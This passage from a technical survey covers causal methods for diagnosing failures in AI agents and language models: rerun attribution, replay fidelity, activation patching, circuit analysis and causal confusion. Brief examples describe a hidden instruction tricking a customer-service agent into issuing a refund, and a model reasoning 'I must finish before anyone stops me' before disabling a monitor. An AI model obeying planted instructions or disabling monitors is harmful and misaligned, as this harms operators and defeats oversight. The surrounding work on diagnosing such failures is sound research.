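The chance that the rule blames a step that had nothing to do with the failure is 27% when $s$ is 10%, and 62% when $s$ is 27.7%. In a run of 20 steps with $s$ at 10%, the rule would wrongly blame about five steps. Trying more replacements would raise this number. *VERSE* is stricter and counts a fix only if it passes twice, which lowers the chance of a lucky pass to 1% when $s$ is 10% and 8% when it is 27.7%. An unchanged rerun is still the better control because it measures $s$ instead of assuming that it is small.

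*CausalFlow* also reruns the agent less than its definition suggests. On at least two of its four benchmarks, both involving web browsing, a language model instead predicts how the changed run would have ended. A manual check of 30 repairs on each of these benchmarks found that 90.9% and 86.2% of the accepted repairs were correct.

The repair prompts include the correct answer to the task, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 6 points on one browsing benchmark and 21 points on the other, SealQA Hard. The main repair rate on SealQA Hard was 21.9%, so without the answer the method may repair almost nothing there. If a replacement step contains the answer, the run can succeed even when the original step was sound. On programming tasks, where a real program tests the result, removing the answer did not lower the repair rate.

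### Why early steps seem to matter

Resampling a step means drawing the agent's action again from the same model. As noted earlier, this can make an irrelevant early step seem to matter, since the agent redoes the later steps too. Consider a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, and issues the refund. Suppose that the hidden instruction fools it 30% of the time whenever it makes this decision, and that nothing else matters. Starting from a run that failed, resampling gives:

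| Step resampled | Failure rate afterwards | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 30% | 70 points |
| 2. Decide to refund | 30% | 70 points |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% | none |

Looking up the order seems as important as the decision, but only because it gives the agent another chance to decide correctly. The same thing may have happened in the late-delivery example. Repeating the original action at step 42 led to three successes and repeating the faulty email led to only one, perhaps because the agent wrote a new email at step 43 after repeating step 42.

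Shah resolves this with a *point-of-commitment* rule, which attributes the failure to the latest step where resampling changes the failure rate by more than chance would explain. Here that is the decision at step 2, after which the agent is committed to the refund.

The rule finds the last step at which the failure could have been avoided, which may not be the step where it began. Suppose the agent ends with a check that catches wrong refunds 20% of the time. Resampling the check would lower the failure rate from 100% to 80%, and with enough reruns the rule would select the check. An operator might reasonably want to improve the check, but the root cause was the decision to refund.

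Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, avoid the problem by comparing the success rate just before each step with the rate just after it. Write $V_t$ for the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the history up to and including step $t$. The loss at step $t$ is then

$$\Delta_t = V_{t-1} - V_t.$$

In the refund example without the final check, $V$ is 70% at the start, 70% after the lookup, and 0% after the decision, so the entire 70-point loss occurs at the decision. In any failed run, the losses from each step add up to the success rate at the start, because $V$ ends at zero.

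Shen and colleagues measured these curves for a coding agent that fixes real bugs in open-source software. They studied 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 reruns for each. In one run, the agent's success rate fell at step 6 from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32, after an ordinary file search led it to the wrong part of the program.

Most failures had no such cliff. In 30 of the 47, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Even with hundreds of reruns, the method often cannot identify the step that reduced the chance of success the most. In simulations based on the measured curves, it picked the exact step only 28% of the time. Shen and colleagues place more trust in the *point of no return*, the earliest step from which they can show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success stays below 15%.

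Four language models also read the same 47 transcripts and picked a step as the cause of each failure. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps they picked, and only 7 of their 188 answers were the step where it fell most. A human annotator did not do much better, since the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. The models tended to pick the step where a wrong diagnosis appeared in writing or in an edit, but the agent had often adopted that diagnosis earlier.

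Shen and colleagues estimate that abandoning a failing run and starting afresh at the point identified from the curve would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, assuming the operator never abandons a run that was going to succeed. Starting afresh at the step a language model identified as the cause of the failure would lower the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the models also found mistakes in successful runs.

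A curve of this kind measures each action against what the same agent usually does. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, its success rate is zero from the start and cannot fall. Of the 150 tasks in the study, 28 failed in all eight initial runs, and only 21 had the mix of successes and failures that the method needs. Resampling would also fail to reveal a missing tool, such as the one DoVer's browsing agent needed to reach the bottom of a page. Finding a fault present in every run requires changing something about the agent or its environment.

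### Failures that need two errors

When a failure requires two errors together, testing one step at a time gives misleading totals. Shah tests this with an artificial three-step run that fails only if the first two steps both go wrong; the third has no effect. His figures imply that each of the first two goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled, so a fresh run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Since the recorded run did fail, the failure probability to explain is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

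The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, divides this total between the steps. Let $v(S)$ be the failure probability when the steps in $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent redoes the others. With neither error kept, $v = 0.09$. With one kept, it is 0.3, and with both it is 1. We can add the two errors in either order, and each one's Shapley value is the average of what it adds:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455.$$

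The methods divide the blame quite differently:

| Method | First error | Second error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample one step and everything after it | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Loss of success at each step, in order | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

Resampling counts some of the effect twice. The step-by-step losses have the right sum but put most of the blame on the second error, because the run could still have succeeded after the first. The Shapley value treats the two errors alike. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors and about 0 for the third step. Its estimates summed to 0.909, compared with the exact total of 0.91.

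An engineer can't tell from an even split how many errors to repair. Suppose either error alone would have been enough to cause the failure. The failure probability with neither error kept is then 0.51, and each error gets a Shapley value of 0.245, which is again an even split. But repairing just one error would leave the failure in place, whereas in Shah's example repairing either one prevents it. To test directly which case applies, the engineer can rerun the agent with neither error corrected, with each corrected alone, and with both corrected.

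Computing the Shapley value also requires many reruns, since $n$ steps have $2^n$ subsets. Shah samples random orders of the steps to reduce the number. With a real agent, some combinations of kept and redone steps may make little sense. For example, keeping a later action while redoing an earlier one can force the agent to refund an order it never looked up in the new run.

Shah tested the point-of-commitment rule and the Shapley estimates only on synthetic causal models, where the right answer is known in advance, and his agent demonstrations use simulated tools. The tests show that the calculations work when their assumptions hold, but not how often they would find the right steps in a real agent's failure.

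### Whether the restored run matches the original

All these comparisons assume that restoring a run returns it to its earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, so any difference between two continuations had to come from the environment.

In one experiment, researchers saved 24 states, restored copies of each, and compared how the copies and the original run continued. The copies matched the saved snapshots byte for byte, and five copies of the same state always behaved alike. But the copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the environment's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Restoring that position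 removed every divergence.

An investigator who only checks that restored copies agree with one another, or only looks at final results, would therefore miss the problem. The fixed program retried every failed call, and its final grade was the same in every comparison. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change what a language model does, but an agent that meets an unexpected tool failure might well take different steps.

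Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed outputs, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every action, 68 did. Most of the difference came from the printed expiry times of login tokens. If printed text is ignored, the counts rise to 66 and 70. The printed text hardly matters when replaying recorded actions, but an agent that continues from the restored state reads it and could react to it.

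In one case, two restorations of the same run agreed on all three checks. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program in both, and it added a playlist entry in one but got an authorization error in the other. Logging out had different consequences because one restoration had reused a single login token throughout while the other had created 20 different ones, a difference that none of the checks covered.

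Restoration can also fail visibly. Shen and colleagues could reproduce 70 of the 94 runs they tried and dropped the rest, so their results cover failures in fairly predictable environments. Runs can also be hard to reproduce when the language model is on someone else's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same random seed, none of four comparable outputs matched the original, while all 34 matched on a server they controlled. For hosted models, an investigator may have to compare success rates over many reruns instead of reproducing individual runs.

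Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should provide:

- **An intervention.** The same agent continues from the same restored state with the suspected item removed, replaced or attributed to a different source. A method that avoids reruns is acceptable only if its accuracy has support from a representative set of cases with reruns.
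- **A measured replay check.** If the claim depends on reproducing a run exactly, the report gives the rate at which restored runs with an unedited history match the original. If it depends on success rates, the report shows that restored and original runs have similar rates, within a margin fixed in advance.
- **A test of the check itself.** The investigator makes deliberate changes to a state and confirms that the check detects them.

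Several methods, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, rerun agents from the middle of a run, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported a measured check of this kind. Their own two measurements do not apply the full standard either. The earlier tests of arrows between error types in EDGE lacked the unchanged rerun that this standard requires.

### Testing explanations of unwanted behavior

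The same approach can test why an agent behaved badly when no single action looks wrong. Suppose an agent deletes files that its operator wanted to keep, perhaps because the instruction "clean up the folder" was ambiguous. The investigator can restore the run, rewrite the instruction to say which files to keep, and compare how often the agent deletes them. If clearer wording ends the deletions, the investigator has little need to suppose that the agent had some other motive.

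Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarize several experiments that make controlled changes to an agent's history. In one, Liu, Li and colleagues studied models in repeated games where cooperation pays off if both sides keep it up. They replaced rounds in an 80-round history with invented rounds of cooperation. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, with smaller gains for weaker models. The history stayed the same length, so the content of the earlier rounds must have caused the uncooperative behavior.

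Chen, Su and colleagues gave models wrong claims in mathematical and logical arguments, changing only where the claims seemed to come from. The models openly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it appeared in their own earlier reasoning. The experiment shows that a model that leaves an error uncorrected often has the knowledge to spot it, although a reviewer reading the transcript might conclude that it does not.

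Investigators can also resample a model's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they act. They cut the text before a chosen sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare how often the unwanted action follows with and without the idea in that sentence. For example, a model might write "I must finish before anyone stops me" and then disable a monitor. If it disables the monitor equally often when its reasoning leaves out that idea, the sentence explains little about the action. Investigators need to read the new continuations to make this comparison, because the model may express the same idea in other words a few lines later.

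Editing an agent's history does not undo the changes the agent has already made to its environment. Suppose a coding agent has broken a program, and the investigator removes the mistake from its history but leaves the program broken. The agent now faces a situation that could never have arisen naturally, because nothing in its history explains the damage. The test also measures only the direct effect of what the agent reads, and leaves out the effect of the damage itself, which can be large. In an experiment by Jin, Tung and colleagues, coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct copy of the program, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work.

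## Intervening inside a neural network to locate a fault

Rerunning an agent can trace a failure to one decision, but not to a particular part of the language model that made it. An investigator who has the model's weights can also change individual parts of the network while it computes an answer. Such interventions are part of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field.

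Random sampling complicates agent reruns but not interventions inside a network, because the model computes its scores for the next token before any sampling takes place. Two passes over the same prompt therefore differ only in what the investigator changed, apart from tiny rounding errors.

### Layers, attention heads and activations

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an *MLP*, a small network that processes each position separately. Each of these parts adds its output to a running total at each position, the *residual stream*, which later parts take as input. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. A part's *activation*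 is its output on a particular prompt.

The causal graph is known from the architecture, in which earlier layers affect later ones and never the reverse. But the running total also carries information around every part, which makes it hard to tell how much of an effect comes from the part itself.

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two scores, called the *logit difference*, was 3.56, which makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.

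### Patching and ablation

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain activation patching with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the output of one part, such as an attention head.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace that part's output with the stored one and let everything after it recompute.

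If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that part of the network matters for recalling where a landmark is. The investigator repeats the test for every part and many pairs of prompts.

*Ablation* removes a part's contribution without substituting a specific output from another prompt. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the usual average. They instead used *mean ablation*, which replaces the output with the part's average over a set of similar sentences. These sentences each had three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar but lost the information that one name had occurred twice.

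The choice of substitute affects which components patching ranks as important. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared patching from three-name sentences with patching from sentences in which the two names had swapped places. The swapped sentences still repeat a name, and with them the four heads that help detect repetition by matching earlier patterns all fell outside the 26 most important. One of those heads had ranked second with the three-name sentences.

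### A circuit for choosing the right name

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts that carries out some task. Wang and colleagues found theirs by working backwards from the final scores with *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They first patched the direct route from each head to the scores. Three heads clearly favored the right name, among them head 9.9 (the tenth head of the tenth layer, as numbering starts at zero), and two clearly opposed it. The researchers then looked for the heads that influenced those three, and so on back to the prompt. The result was a circuit of 26 heads:

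| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token | detect that "John" has already occurred, and where |
| S-Inhibition | use this signal to turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | copy the name mainly when the Name Movers are out of action |

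With every other head ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

The circuit also led the researchers to a fault. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model then scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. They also don't fully understand the failures, since the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well, which never happened in the sentences they had analyzed.

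A stricter test showed that the circuit was incomplete. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave both with similar performance. The circuit passed this test when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

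### Adding a part's signal and taking it away

Patching works in two directions, and they measure different effects. *Denoising* runs the altered prompt and restores one part's original output. *Noising* runs the original prompt and gives one part its output from the altered prompt. Write $Y(x,m)$ for the logit difference when the prompt is $x$ and the chosen part outputs $m$, with subscript 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the altered one. Then

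$$\text{denoising} = Y(x_0,m_1) - Y(x_0,m_0), \qquad \text{noising} = Y(x_1,m_1) - Y(x_1,m_0).$$

This is the mediation analysis applied earlier to the search tool, with the chosen part in place of input length. The two effects differ by the interaction between the chosen part and everything that bypasses it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of restoring and corrupting each of the 144 heads over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Restoring head 9.9 in a three-name sentence raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the original sentence, known as noising, lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. An investigator who used only noising, which is the usual practice, would rank head 9.9 twelfth.

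Denoising, in turn, can miss heads whose signal matters only when other heads are there to act on it. For this reason, the heads that detect repetition contributed almost nothing when the researchers restored them one at a time. Noising ranked all nine of these heads in the top 26, while denoising ranked only one that high. Across all heads, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. It was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The choice between noising and denoising therefore matters less when the prompts are closely matched, though such prompts may also hide parts of the mechanism.

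The effects of single heads don't add up to the effect of a group either. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but shifted the output towards the wrong name when it was ablated, lowering the difference by 1.08.

### Parts that back one another up

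When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, they expected the model to fail at the task. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that this backup behavior came from *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that other layers compensated for an ablated attention layer even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such *self-repair* in several models and across ordinary text, though it was imperfect and noisy.

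Redundancy of this kind defeats the "but for" test in the same way as the arsonist and the lightning did.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the apparent backups are already active before ablation. Suppose one neuron adds 4 points to the model's margin for the right verdict, and a second neuron responds to the first by subtracting 1, leaving a margin of 3. Ablating the first neuron removes its 4 points but also stops the second from subtracting 1, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 4. The second neuron seems to compensate for the loss, although the rule by which it responds to the first has not changed.

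To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the main signal by degrees. They call the setting $\lambda$. It is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for the midpoint between a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 for the counterpart's signal. If a second part follows a fixed rule, its contribution should lie on a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is what it contributes at the midpoint. A negative $\gamma$ makes it a counterweight. A part that switched on only in an emergency would give a flat line followed by a rise.

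The experiments tested four models on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 other neurons and directions that these could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the contributions at settings in between. In the GPT-2 name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

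This is good evidence of a standing mechanism, but Ahmad and colleagues chose the candidates for their visible connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The straight line also holds only for signals within the normal range. Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching set $\lambda$ to different values, which vary from prompt to prompt. Two studies can therefore disagree about a part's importance because they removed different amounts of its signal.

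### What patching one part at a time cannot see

Suppose patching head B raises the logit difference by 0.5. An engineer who plans to repair head A, which feeds B, would like to assume that B will still contribute 0.5 afterwards. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* why patching one part at a time (single-site patching) generally can't test this assumption.

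Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of A and B, each summarized as one number. Both are 0 on the original prompt, and B normally copies A, so $b = a$. Compare two hypotheses about the logit difference, $a + b$ and $a + b + 2a(b-a)$:

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | $a+b+2a(b-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, B recomputes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, hold B at its original output | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
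| Patch both | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Single-site patching provides only the first three rows, and the two hypotheses predict the same results for them. This would be true for any other values too, because patching A makes $b - a$ zero, since B copies the change, and patching B leaves $a$ at zero. Once A has changed, however, moving B from 0 to 3 adds 3 under the first hypothesis and 9 under the second.

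Kadu and colleagues count how much can hide in this way. Suppose the investigator will consider any cubic formula in $a$ and $b$, meaning one whose terms multiply at most three variables together. Such a formula has ten coefficients, for

$$1,\; a,\; b,\; a^2,\; ab,\; b^2,\; a^3,\; a^2b,\; ab^2,\; b^3,$$

so the class of hypotheses has ten dimensions. If B depends on A through a straight-line (affine) relation, patching A moves the network along one line and patching B moves it along another. On each line the formula becomes a cubic in a single variable, which has four coefficients. The lines cross at the unpatched state, so they share one value, and the experiment can fix only 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 numbers. The other 3 of the 10 dimensions are invisible. In the example they are $a(b-a)$ and its products with $a$ and with $b$.

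For $k$ parts, a cubic formula has $\binom{k+3}{3}$ coefficients, and single-site patching determines $1 + 3k$ of them. With five parts, it determines 16 of 56 and leaves the other 40, or 71%, undetermined. More prompts don't help if the network's states stay on the same lines. *Joint patching*, which sets several parts at once, can reach states between those lines.

Connections in real networks are rarely linear. Kadu and colleagues prove that the normalization steps in a network can hide only terms of degree five or more, and that the softmax step, which sets attention weights, hides no polynomial terms. Their exact counts therefore describe idealized connections, not a whole language model.

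The researchers then examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with one pair of attention outputs. Single-site patching could always detect a cubic term to some degree, but its evidence was often weak. The researchers used the connection between the two parts to predict which interaction would be hardest to detect. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean squared size of this interaction was over ten times larger in the states reached by joint patching than in those reached by single-site patching. In 180 runs, joint patching had a larger advantage for this interaction than for 95% of randomly chosen terms. These figures measure how detectable an interaction would be if it existed, not whether it exists. The runs also share prompts and tasks, so the proportions may not carry over to other models.

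### A reassuring result for the known circuit

To find out whether B's effect carries over, the investigator can run the two missing rows of the table. The *transport contrast* compares B's effect with A changed to its effect with A unchanged:

$$T = [Y(A\text{ changed}, B\text{ changed}) - Y(A\text{ changed}, B\text{ original})] - [Y(A\text{ original}, B\text{ changed}) - Y(A\text{ original}, B\text{ original})].$$

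In the example, $T$ is 3 − 3 = 0 under the first hypothesis and 9 − 3 = 6 under the second.

Kadu and colleagues measured it in the GPT-2 name circuit, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by an average of 2.62% of its typical size across the tested states, though the worst state in a typical run differed by 17.4%. A second experiment on 24 new prompts, with its criteria fixed in advance, again found small changes for all eight sentence patterns. The comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to rounding error.

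The result is limited because the experiment set the Name Mover's output to chosen values, whereas S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing what the Name Movers attend to and therefore output. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated one S-Inhibition head and let later heads recompute, the effects of both Negative Name Movers fell by half. The two findings are compatible because the outputs of these heads may combine almost by simple addition even though changing one head alters what another produces.

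Guessing the missing rows from single-site data worked badly. A cubic formula fitted to those data predicted the contrast with a typical error of 7.45 logits, while assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.01. Measuring the contrast takes two more runs for each tested state, which is much less work than dealing with a wrong repair.

### Patching a single direction

A head or layer often carries several kinds of information, so researchers also patch a single *direction*, a weighted combination of a part's numbers. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a direction can make a part look responsible for something it has no role in.

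Suppose part of a network outputs two numbers, (2, 0) on prompt A and (−2, 0) on prompt B. Nothing later in the network uses the first number, but the second could change the answer. An investigator patches from A into B along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise equally. The two activations differ by (2, 2) along that direction, so the patched activation is (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2). The second number is now 2, a value that neither prompt produced, and the answer changes. The patch has opened a dormant route through the second number, but the investigator might conclude that the diagonal stores the information.

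Patching both numbers together reveals the problem in this example. The result is (2, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change.

Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2 small. An automatic search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that does encode position, and confirmed this with further experiments on how the model uses it. Searches for the direction that most changes the answer are especially prone to this error, because they can score dormant pathways as highly as ones the model actually uses.

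### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Engineers who locate a fault inside a network usually hope to repair it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this works, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, a form of denoising. It adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original outputs of a few neighboring layers to see whether the answer returns. They also used ROME, an editing method, to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a new, false answer.

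The strength of the tracing effect at a layer did little to predict how well an edit there would work, although it should predict this if facts are best edited where they are stored. At layer 6, the editing method's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, including layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

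Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that an edit of this kind is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it too can work by activating a dormant route. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fault was in the edited layer, just as fixing a failure by changing an agent's step doesn't show that the failure began at that step.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a stricter standard than listing a network's important parts, because it also tests a hypothesis about what they compute. It matches each variable of a simple algorithm to some part of the network, then requires an intervention on the variable to have the same result as the corresponding intervention on that part.

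Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. An investigator can test this with the sums 2 + 3 + 4 and 5 + 1 + 7. In the hypothesized algorithm, replacing the first sum's subtotal, 5, with the second's, 6, changes the answer from 9 to 10. The investigator takes the part of the network's activation hypothesized to hold the subtotal, copies it from the run on the second sum into the run on the first, and checks whether the network also outputs 10. The share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

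The model solved every sum, but no simple algorithm described all its layers. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were separate, and by layer 11 the model had added them all. Between those layers, each possible subtotal matched the model's computation only some of the time, and the sum of the first two numbers matched best. Pîslar and colleagues got a better match by using different orders of addition for different sums. They could also leave the hardest inputs unexplained, which makes the account more accurate but less informative.

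More than one explanation can match a network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this by checking that at least one input is true but not both. It can also check for "first but not second" or "second but not first", and the network's behavior is the same whichever method it uses.

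The researchers found 85 circuits inside this network that each performed the task perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one.

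These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't identify a single circuit, since many were about equally simple.

### What an investigator may claim

A successful patch shows that changing some part shifts the answer on the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to limit their claims accordingly, by stating the exact quantity they measured, the interventions they allowed, and the rival explanations their evidence can't rule out. For a model that complies with a harmful request it should have refused, the distinctions look like this:

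| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier predicts refusal from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses it |
| Patching a group of heads produces refusal | Changing these heads is enough on the tested prompts | Whether they are necessary, or the only route |
| Adding a direction to the activations makes refusal more common | The direction can control refusal | Whether it is the model's own signal for refusal |

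Testing both noising and denoising helps with the second row, as Joshi and colleagues note, but doesn't rule out other routes.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers should also state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Patching can support a claim about a mechanism only under at least three assumptions: the chosen parts include every causal route, the patch doesn't open dormant routes, and the score measures the behavior in question. None of the 30 papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between coders, 19 or 26 of the papers treated a good test score as enough to support the claim.

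The audit's count of zero is weaker evidence than it appears. Its two coders read titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and an abstract is unlikely to contain a separate section on assumptions. A smaller audit of ten papers searched the main texts and also found no such section, but six of the ten discussed assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose those ten papers by hand, and a single coder judged them. Looking only for a formal section can miss a lot. Wang and colleagues' study of the name circuit, one of the ten, has no such section, but they tested whether the circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest test.

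There is also a case for caring less about finding the one true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful if it predicts what a network will do or helps someone control it, even when other explanations fit equally well. Defenders of the search method that Makelov and colleagues criticized made a similar argument in reply. Some researchers go further and would judge interpretability by success on practical test tasks. On this view, an engineer who wants GPT-2 small to stop confusing Mary and John could try several repairs and keep the one that produces the fewest wrong names on new sentences.

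Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the situations that matter, and whether it does depends on which explanation is true. A repair that works on sentences with two names might fail on a page with six. More tests can find such failures when the engineer knows what to test. A correct account of the mechanism would be more useful for unfamiliar situations, but Barez and colleagues are unsure whether present methods can catch the serious failures that behavioral tests miss.

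## Failures learned from training data that omit the real cause

Interventions inside a network can show which signal it uses, but not why it learned to use that signal. The reason often lies in the training data. If two variables always occur together there, a model can act on either one and fit the data equally well. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin that the player must collect is always on the right. Agents trained on the game can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin, and the mistake would go unnoticed until the coin was moved.

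In other cases the data leave out the real cause, and the model relies on whatever tends to accompany it. The usual check is to test the model on examples held back from training, but this misses both problems because those examples have the same gaps.

### The brake light

*Imitation learning* trains a model to copy an expert. In its simplest form, engineers record what the expert saw and did, then train a network to predict the action from the observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks trained this way to drive. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when it detects a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In this kind of error, called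 *causal confusion*, a model treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as the reason for it.

A rule that ignores the real cause of braking can still match recorded data accurately. Suppose a driver brakes 50 times in 10,000 video frames, for 20 frames each time, and a light visible in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it makes 100 errors and is 99% accurate. A network that detects pedestrians and is right in 98% of frames would score lower. But a car that follows the light will never brake, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

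The brake light predicts the driver's next action because both have a common cause a moment earlier. The pedestrian who made the driver brake is usually still in the road, so the driver keeps braking. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light, and the old correlation disappears.

Extra information can therefore improve a network's predictions and make its behavior worse. de Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to what the network saw. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-back recordings but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier driving study, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one network saw where the car had recently been and another did not:

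| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
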